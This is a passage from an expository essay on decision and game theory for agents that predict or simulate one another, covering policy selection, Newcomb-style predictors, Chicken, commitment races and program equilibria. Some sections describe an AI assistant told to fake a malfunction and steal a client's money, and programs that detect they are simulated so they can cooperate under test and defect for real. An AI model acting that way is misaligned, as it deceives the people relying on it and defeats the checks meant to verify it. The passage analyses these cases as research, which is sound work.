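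### Choosing a policy early

One fix is therefore for the agent to decide in advance how it will use its later conclusions. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) develops this idea using a logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. The agent runs the inductor briefly and uses the resulting probabilities to choose a policy for acting on what it learns later. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows that policy.

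Suppose the agent can run the inductor for a million stages and the predictor can run it for a thousand. If the agent chooses its policy at stage 20, the predictor can repeat those 20 stages and see which policy it chose. At stage 20 the agent doesn't yet know the forecast, but it can know that agents who adopt a one-boxing policy tend to find the box full, so it adopts that policy. If it waited until stage 10,000, it could already know the forecast, and the predictor couldn't run the inductor far enough to see its choice.

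The best policy depends on how the predictor responds to its own uncertainty. If it fills the box whenever it thinks one-boxing is at least 95% likely, the agent can take one box slightly more than 95% of the time and gain just under $50 on average compared with always taking one box. If the predictor puts in an amount proportional to the probability of one-boxing, each extra percentage point adds $10,000 to the box and costs the agent only $10, so the agent should always take one box.

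Demski applies the same method to an agent whose creator wants it to plant flowers. The creator examines the agent's code and runs it only if they can predict that it will plant them. The agent would rather not plant flowers, but it prefers planting them to never existing. The problem has the same structure as Drescher's, with existence in place of the million dollars. If the agent chooses its policy before it knows that it exists, it will plant the flowers. The method can fail if the agent's starting information includes facts about itself or what its sensors detect, because it may then know from the beginning that it exists.

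It is hard to know when the agent should choose its policy. If it chooses too early, its beliefs are too poor to recognise a good policy. If it chooses too late, it has already learned things it would have been better off not knowing. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it gives no guidance about when to choose. A commenter suggested using an even earlier stage to decide how the agent should select its policy. Another replied that this would better protect the agent from learning too much, but would rely more on its least reliable beliefs.

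The method solves the five-and-ten problem because the agent occasionally acts at random, so it sometimes takes the $10 and discovers what it gets. But this randomness creates a new problem. In Demski's example, a troll blows up a bridge whenever the agent crosses it at random. The agent gets 5 for staying put, 10 for crossing safely and 0 if the bridge blows up. If the agent could prove that crossing yields 0, it would cross only at random, and the troll would make the statement true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can therefore prove the statement, as it could with the $5, so it never crosses deliberately. Choosing the policy earlier only delays this result. Demski hadn't checked the argument in detail, and one commenter doubted that it works.

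### Learning over repeated rounds

An agent might also learn to take one box by meeting the predictor many times. Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Taking one box then costs the agent $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, which is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent today. A defender of this approach argues that an agent that still takes both boxes is merely impatient, and is doing what it wants because it prefers money now to much more money later.

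A critic replies that impatience can't be the whole explanation. If both parties think for a while before the first round, and the predictor can read the agent's code and has studied similar cases, its forecast may be right in the first round. An agent disposed to take one box would then be richer immediately. Repetition also gives an agent no reason to take one box in the last round. If the predictor foresees that, the agent gains nothing by taking one box in the round before, and the same reasoning can remove the incentive from many earlier rounds.

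The defender doubts that such a weak predictor could be reliable from the start, because a stronger agent could simulate it and do the opposite of what it predicts. The critic accepts that the agent could do this, but says it has no reason to. The defender also asks how the agent could know that the first forecast will be right. The agent might know this from having met many other predictors, but then it could also have learned from them that taking one box pays.

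Both then move towards the same answer. The critic suggests that the agent could practise on smaller problems and learn when to decide early, while the predictor can still follow its reasoning. The defender describes a predictor who simulates the agent unless the agent runs programs that take too much computation to copy, in which case the predictor might forecast two-boxing by default. Over many rounds, the agent can learn that it gets the million if it avoids such programs and takes one box.

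The critic seems right about the first round, where an agent can do badly without being impatient. But in the defender's model, the agent can learn from experience to treat its own thinking as having consequences, because a long calculation can cost it a million dollars even if it ends in the right choice.

### Whether the problem is fair

The problem is consistent, although one commenter on Slepnev's post thought it contradicted itself because the predictor foresees the agent's choice, yet the agent assumes the forecast would be the same whatever it chose. The predictor expects two-boxing and the agent takes both boxes, so the forecast is correct. The agent's assumption is about what would happen if it chose differently, so it can lead to a bad choice without contradicting anything that happens.

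Another commenter said that the problem doesn't specify what the predictor does if it finds no proof either way. The version with PA and ZFC specifies that the predictor leaves the box empty in that case.

The charge of unfairness is harder to answer. Two agents might both take one box, the first after a short calculation and the second after a calculation too long for the predictor to follow. The predictor may fill the box only for the first agent, so the second loses a million dollars because of how it decides, as in the cases that Yudkowsky and Soares call unfair. Someone answering *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a fair problem* defined three equivalent classes of fair problems for UDT and found that Agent Simulates Predictor fits none of them.

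Another reply is to imagine a long series of such problems in which the predictor learns from earlier rounds. The predictor would eventually recognise any consistent policy, however the agent arrived at it, so only the policy would matter. This makes the series fair, but it doesn't make a single encounter fair if the predictor has only the agent's code to work from.

The answerer who claimed the number game thinks there is little use in deciding which problems are fair, because agents have to deal with the problems they meet. The person who started the discussion expected a theory that did well on this problem to do badly on others. The answerer replied that an agent could first identify the kind of problem it faces and then apply whichever theory suits it. This works against Drescher's predictor only if the agent can identify the problem by reasoning simple enough for the predictor to follow.

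## Players who simulate each other in games

An agent that can work out another player's move may end up adapting to it. In the number game, the agent that could simulate the human had to settle for $1 because the human wrote 9. The same thing happens in Chicken, a standard game of conflict, but in some other games both players gain when one can simulate the other.

### Chicken against a perfect predictor

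Ann and Ben drive towards each other, and each can swerve or drive on. Each would most like to drive on while the other swerves, but a crash is by far the worst outcome for both. Ann's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Ben swerves | Ben drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann drives on | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

If neither driver can predict the other, the game has three Nash equilibria, which are pairs of strategies where neither driver can gain by changing only their own. In two of them, one driver swerves and the other drives on. In the third, each drives on with probability 1/10, so they crash one time in a hundred and each gets −0.1 on average.

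Now suppose that Ben can predict Ann perfectly and both of them know it. If Ann drives on, Ben foresees this and swerves, because losing 1 is better than losing 10. If she swerves, he drives on. Ann therefore chooses between gaining 1 and losing 1, so she drives on and Ben loses 1. The political scientist Steven Brams called this the paradox of omniscience in his 1983 book *Superior Beings*, a game-theoretic study of how people should act towards a being with godlike powers.

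Ben loses only because Ann knows he can predict her choice. If she took him for an ordinary driver and drove on one time in ten, he could make the best reply each time and average a payoff of 0.8.

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) how bargainers can gain by giving up some options, as long as the other side finds out. In a well-known illustration, a driver throws her steering wheel out of the window where her opponent can see it. Ann doesn't need to do this, because Ben already knows that she will drive on. She is the leader even if they both act at the same moment. Ben could take the lead from her by committing to drive on no matter what he foresees, as long as she knew he had.

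### A player who gains from being checked

In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) study games in which one player can pay to simulate the other. The simulator learns exactly what the other player will do and then makes the best reply.

In the main example, Alice has $100,000 in an account that pays no interest. A company called Bobble offers an AI assistant to manage the money. If Bobble has told the AI to cooperate, the AI earns a $50,000 profit, which Alice and Bobble share equally. But Bobble may have told it to defect by faking a malfunction and taking the whole $150,000. Bobble shares some of the AI's source code, so Alice can pay a programmer $7,000 to run the AI in isolation and see what it will do. The table shows gains and losses in thousands of dollars, with Alice's first.

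| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice trusts | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| Alice walks out | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Alice simulates, then decides | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

If Alice can't simulate, she walks out in every equilibrium, because Bobble would defect if it expected her to trust it. If she can, simulating every time isn't an equilibrium, because Bobble would then always cooperate and Alice could save $7,000 by trusting it without simulating. Bobble would then go back to defecting.

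There is an equilibrium in which both of them randomise. Let *d* be the chance that Bobble defects and *t* the chance that Alice trusts blindly instead of simulating. Alice is indifferent between the two when

25 − 125*d* = 18 − 25*d*

which gives *d* = 7%. Bobble is indifferent between cooperating and defecting when 25 = 150*t*, which gives *t* = 1/6. Alice therefore simulates five times in six. On average she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000, whereas both got nothing before. Bobble still steals the money about 1.2% of the time.

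Alice simulates Bobble five times in six even if simulation becomes cheaper, because that figure depends only on Bobble's payoffs. The cost affects how often Bobble defects. If simulation costs *c* thousand dollars, Bobble defects *c*% of the time. At $1,000, it defects 1% of the time and Alice gains $23,750. At $20,000, it defects 20% of the time and she gains nothing. Kovařík and colleagues prove that other games follow the same pattern. The simulator's strategy stays the same and the simulated player's strategy changes linearly with the cost, except at a finite number of costs where the equilibria change abruptly.

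The original equilibrium can also remain. If Alice expects Bobble to defect at least 72% of the time, simulating Bobble isn't worth the $7,000 cost, so she walks out. But if someone paid her to simulate Bobble, she would do it every time and Bobble would always cooperate.

The simulated player leads in this game, as in Chicken. Ann uses the lead to make Ben give way, while Bobble uses it to make itself trustworthy. Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which both players would do better than in any existing equilibrium if the simulated player could move first in full view. They prove that such a game gains an equilibrium that is better for both players than any it had before, provided that simulating reduces the simulator's payoff by a small enough amount. The proof assumes that when several replies are equally good for the simulator, its choice among them never affects the simulated player's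 payoff.

### When simulation does harm

Simulation can hurt the simulator even if it is free and voluntary. In another of their examples, the simulator chooses the row and the other player chooses the column. The simulator's payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The column player does better with Left whatever the row player does, so without simulation the row player chooses Down and gets 2. Letting the row player simulate the column player for free adds an equilibrium in which the column player chooses Right, knowing that the row player will see this and reply with Up. The column player then gets 2 instead of 1, and the row player gets 1 instead of 2.

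In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, only the simulator can benefit from simulation. In other games, both players can lose if their cooperation depends on a secret. Kovařík and colleagues describe two people who could start a business together and earn 100 each. The second would then protect her share with a four-letter password. The first wouldn't try to guess it, because there are 456,976 possibilities and a wrong guess would send him to jail. But if he could easily simulate her choosing a password, he would steal the money. She would foresee this and refuse to start the business, so both would get nothing.

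It is provably intractable, in general, to compute whether simulation will help the players by adding an equilibrium that is at least as good for both of them as every existing one. The problem is much easier if simulating takes little from the simulating player's payoff and the payoffs contain no ties or other special coincidences. The time needed to find every equilibrium then grows only in proportion to the number of cells in the payoff table.

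The model assumes that the simulated player can't hand over fake source code or behave differently when it detects a simulation. It also assumes that the simulator always makes its best reply, which makes it a follower. A simulator that could commit to a different reply would be the leader instead, like the tester who designs the rule for releasing an agent.

### Commitment races

If both players can bind themselves, each wants to do it before the other. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, discusses agents he calls consequentialists, which choose acts entirely by their expected consequences. These agents don't care whether their present options result from someone's past malice. If Ben is a consequentialist, he will swerve for a driver who has thrown away her steering wheel, even if she did it to exploit people like him. Anyone who knows this about Ben has a reason to commit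 early.

What matters here is whether a player commits before or after thinking about the other, not who acts first in time. Suppose Ann and Ben are programs that will meet tomorrow and can read each other's code today. If Ben works out that Ann will drive on, his best plan is to swerve. He would do better to commit to driving on before thinking about Ann, so that when she thinks about him, she finds that he won't swerve. Ann can reason the same way, and if both commit before thinking about each other, they crash.

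A player who commits this early doesn't know whether its opponent has already committed or what the opponent might accept. Deciding early helped against Drescher's predictor, who rewarded it, but in Chicken it helps only if the other player hasn't done the same.

A forum post from 2025, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, proposed that a superintelligent AI should not simulate the other side until it had made its own commitment. In April 2025 its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument and fell back on the weaker claim that, if both sides race and their commitments conflict slightly, the proposal might still stop the conflict from becoming a disaster. Suppose two players dividing $10 have committed to demanding $6 and $5. Their demands exceed the total by only $1, so it would be a great waste if both got nothing. Refusing to simulate the other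 player protects an agent from being influenced by the other's threats, but it can't stop two agents in a game of chicken from both committing to drive on.

Demski's *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (2018) informally describes who is ahead in such a race in terms of "logical time", an order among computations. If one agent can use the result of another's reasoning in its own, that result lies in its logical past, regardless of when each computation runs. Ben, who predicts Ann, is later than Ann in logical time even if they turn their wheels at the same moment. A one-time game then resembles one round in a series, because players can work out how agents like them behave in similar games and treat the answers as a record of earlier rounds.

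This order is difficult to make precise. Two agents may each predict the other, so that each is both earlier and later than its opponent. The more powerful agent does not always come later, since Drescher's weak predictor could foresee a much stronger agent's choice. An agent may also think about one part of its opponent's behaviour and ignore another, in which case it has no single place in the order.

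### Programs that read each other's code

Game theorists have made commitments of this kind precise by letting programs play for people. Each player writes a program, and each program receives the other's source code before choosing an act. The players therefore commit to response functions instead of acts. R. Preston McAfee described such games in 1984, and several others reinvented them. In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium" for a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs.

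The usual test is a prisoner's dilemma, here with payoffs from 0 to 3 and Ann's payoff first:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| Ann cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Ann defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Ann and Ben choose acts directly, both defect. But they could both submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both programs then cooperate. If Ben submitted anything else, Ann's program would defect and he would get at most 1, so neither player has a reason to change.

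Caspar Oesterheld, one of the researchers behind the trust game, explained the weakness of this solution in the podcast episode *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). The programs cooperate only if their code is identical, so an extra space in one makes both defect. So does a harmless rewording, such as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate". Two people who write their programs separately are unlikely to match every character. Oesterheld also recalled a tournament from around 2014 in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. He thought the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

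### Ending the regress

A program can avoid these problems by responding to what its opponent does instead of how its code is written. The simplest way is to run the opponent's program and copy its choice, but this fails if both players try it:

1. Ann's program runs Ben's to see what it will do.
2. Ben's program can't answer until it has run Ann's.
3. This second run of Ann's program can't answer until it has run Ben's again, and so on without end.

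If two programs each simulate the other before choosing, neither simulation ever ends. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate without simulating anyone, with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies its choice. Oesterheld calls this program the ε-grounded Fair Bot and compares it to "tit for tat", a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

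When two of these programs meet, each starts a chain of simulations. The chain ends as soon as one run cooperates outright, and every run above it copies that choice, so both players cooperate. Let *L* be the expected number of runs in a chain, including the first. There is always one run, and with probability 1 − ε it starts another chain of the same expected length. Therefore:

*L* = 1 + (1 − ε)*L*

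*L* = 1/ε

If ε is 0.1, the average chain has ten runs.

Suppose that Ben submits a program that always defects. Ann's program cooperates with probability ε and otherwise copies his defection, so he gets:

3ε + 1 × (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε

This is no more than the 2 he would get from mutual cooperation when ε is at most 1/2. Partial defection doesn't help him either. If his program cooperates with probability *p*, Ann's cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*. In this game, cooperating costs a player 1 and gives the other 2, so Ben's expected payoff is:

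1 − *p* + 2[ε + (1 − ε)*p*] = 1 + 2ε + *p*(1 − 2ε)

When ε is below 1/2, this rises as *p* rises, so Ben does best to cooperate every time.

| ε | Average runs in a chain | Payoff from always defecting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 |

A smaller ε takes more computation but gives defectors less. The upper limit on ε depends on the payoffs. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, which allow ε to be as high as 2/3.

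The method relies on self-locating uncertainty, as does a test before an agent's release. This means the agent cannot distinguish a simulation from the real situation. If Ben's program could detect that it was in a simulation, it could cooperate there and defect in the real game, and Ben would get 3.

This method doesn't require the players to accept a controversial decision theory, whereas cooperation between the twins does. Ann's program runs Ben's, so the program Ben writes affects what Ann's does. Even an agent who follows causal decision theory therefore has a reason to write a program that cooperates.

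Programs can also use proofs instead of simulations. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) constructs programs that can cooperate with opponents written differently, but never cooperate when the opponent defects. The simplest kind cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. Two such programs cooperate with each other instead of waiting for each other forever. Each can prove that if their cooperation is provable, they will cooperate. Löb's theorem, which also led the agent to take $5 instead of $10, then implies that their cooperation is provable, so they cooperate.

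Oesterheld shows that the proof-based program and the Fair Bot cooperate with each other. The proof-based program cooperates if it can prove that the Fair Bot will, and the Fair Bot either cooperates outright or copies the proof-based program's action. The proof-based program can prove this about the Fair Bot, so Löb's theorem applies again. The program that looks for exact copies of itself doesn't cooperate with either.

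A stricter program in the same family, PrudentBot, also defects against opponents that cooperate unconditionally. To recognise them, it checks whether its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. The Fair Bot fails this check if the check requires certain defection, because the Fair Bot cooperates with an unconditional defector with probability ε. PrudentBot and the Fair Bot cooperate with each other if the check accepts defection with probability 1 − ε. Proof-based programs avoid the Fair Bot's small losses against defectors, but it may be impossible in practice to prove anything useful about a large neural network, whereas simulating one requires only running it.

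### Simulating the whole game

In the Fair Bot's solution, each player simulates the other separately. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) instead studies players who share one device that simulates their whole interaction and shows them the result before they choose.

A single simulation wouldn't help in a prisoner's dilemma. The real players see a simulation on the screen, so they know they are real and that nothing they do will affect the other player's choice. They defect, whatever the simulated players did. The device must therefore let the simulated players watch a simulation of their own, in which the players watch another, and so on. To stop this from continuing forever, each request for a simulation fails with a small probability, such as 1%. The innermost players then choose without seeing a simulation, and the players at each level above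 see every choice made below them.

Suppose that both players cooperate unless they have seen a defection. Anyone about to choose has a 1% chance of being real. If they are real, defecting raises their payoff from 2 to 3. If they are simulated, defecting makes the players above them defect, which lowers the real player's payoff from 2 to 1. With a chance *r* that the device refuses, the expected gain from defecting is:

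*r* × 1 − (1 − *r*) × 1 = 2*r* − 1

Cooperation is therefore stable if *r* is at most 1/2, the same limit as for ε. As in Newcomb's problem, the simulated players must care about the real payoffs.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that this arrangement is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game in which later rounds matter less. The innermost simulation finishes first, so it corresponds to the first round, and the real choice comes last. If the device allows each simulation with probability *p*, the chance that the real choice comes after exactly *k* simulations is *p*ᵏ(1 − *p*). In the repeated game, this is the weight players give to the payoff that follows *k* earlier rounds. Each strategy therefore gives the same expected payoffs in both games.

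The beliefs of the players inside the simulations also match. Halfers and thirders disagree when several instances of a player have exactly the same information. But here each player can count the simulations below them before choosing, and no other instance of that player sees the same number, so most rules for self-locating belief agree on the chance that the player is real.

Because of this equivalence, a "folk theorem" applies, which is a type of result showing that repeated games can support many outcomes. If the device refuses rarely enough, the game has an equilibrium for any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the minimum the others could hold that player to. Some of these outcomes are far from fair. For example, one player could demand to defect while the other cooperates whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium.

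A known limit on the number of simulations makes cooperation impossible in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who saw the maximum number would know they were real, so they would defect. The players one level down would realise that nobody above them could respond to cooperation, so they would defect too. The same reasoning applies at every level below.

The device also has to keep simulated players from detecting that they are simulated. Kovařík and colleagues think this is easy in a simple setting, such as one where two donors give a trusted third party programs that decide how much each donates after seeing the results of earlier simulations. Preventing detection would be much harder if the programs could log in to the donors' bank accounts, because the third party would need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

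### Games with more players

The Fair Bot runs into trouble if it has to simulate more than one opponent. Suppose that three programs each cooperate outright with probability 0.1 and otherwise simulate both of the others. If *f* is the chance that a program ever finishes, then:

*f* = 0.1 + 0.9*f*²

The smaller solution, which is the correct one here, is 1/9. Eight times out of nine, the simulations multiply forever.

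*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) describes a way to prevent programs from simulating each other forever. Each program gets a list of random numbers that determines its "time step". A program at the first step acts immediately. A program at a later step simulates the others with shortened lists, which put them at earlier steps, so the simulations must eventually stop. The programs also need to store their results, because otherwise the expected running time is infinite for small ε.

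If all the programs share one list, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem as broad as the one for joint simulation. If each program has its own list, the programs can't reach some of the outcomes the theorem covers. In their example, three pirates have 30 gold pieces. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. If one defects, the defector escapes with 14 and the other two get nothing. Two pirates who hire a lawyer can force a split of 9 each, but one pirate with a lawyer can't stop a defector.

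Suppose that the first pirate's program uses its random numbers to defect with probability 3/4. The other two detect this with probability at most 3/4 each, independently of one another. If each hires a lawyer on detecting it, both have lawyers at most 9/16 of the time. The first pirate then expects at least:

(9/16) × 9 + (7/16) × (3/4 × 14 + 1/4 × 10) = 10.75

This is more than the 10 from cooperating. If the other two respond by defecting instead, the first pirate still gets about 10.66. With shared random numbers, the other two could hire their lawyers at the same time, and the plan would fail.

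No other design based only on simulation can keep these pirates cooperating without shared randomness. Cooper and colleagues prove that any program that uses its opponents' code only to run it can be assigned a time step, and can respond only to deviations at earlier steps. This is close to an exact version of logical time for these programs, except that each program's place in the order is redrawn at random every time it runs.

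Separate lists are enough for a full folk theorem, without shared randomness, if each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's act. The prisoner's dilemma above is such a game, because cooperating always lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2.

In some games, a program can do better by simulating its opponent more than once. In one of Cooper and colleagues' examples, the first player can keep $3 or send it to the second, which doubles it. The second player can then keep all $6 or return $4. Suppose that the second player's program is greedy with probability *q*, and the first sends the money only if every simulation is fair. With one simulation, the second player gets:

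(1 − *q*)(2 + 4*q*)

This reaches $2.25 when *q* is 1/4, which is more than the $2 from always being fair. With two independent simulations, the second player gets:

(1 − *q*)²(2 + 4*q*) = 2 − 6*q*² + 4*q*³

This is never more than $2, so greed is no longer profitable. The second test works like the tester's repeated trials. It is possible here because the second player's program doesn't simulate anyone.

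### Who leads when each copies the other

When two Fair Bots meet, Ann's program copies a simulation of Ben's, and Ben's copies a simulation of Ann's, so neither real choice is a response to the other. Within each chain of simulations, the simulated program leads and the one that copies it follows, so the runs in the middle do both. The final run cooperates without simulating anyone, and all the runs above it cooperate as a result. If ε is 0.1, the chain that Ann's program starts ends with a run of her own program about 53% of the time and with a run of Ben's otherwise. So neither player leads in choosing acts.

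Reading each other's code lets players cooperate, but they can still race to set the terms by committing to a program first. Suppose Ann publishes her program before Ben chooses his. Hers cooperates 60% of the time with one specific program, which always cooperates with hers, and defects against every other program. If Ben submits the program she specified, he gets 1.2 and she gets 2.4. If he submits any other, he gets at most 1, so he submits the one she wants. Ben would like to publish a similar demand before she does. But if both publish such programs without seeing the other's, neither program is the one the other specified, and both defect.

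Kovařík and colleagues expect joint simulation to benefit everyone in practice, because players would have to agree to take part and would do so only if they expected to gain. Ben would refuse any arrangement that left him with less than the 1 he gets from mutual defection. But he gains from Ann's terms too, so being able to refuse doesn't guarantee him an equal share.
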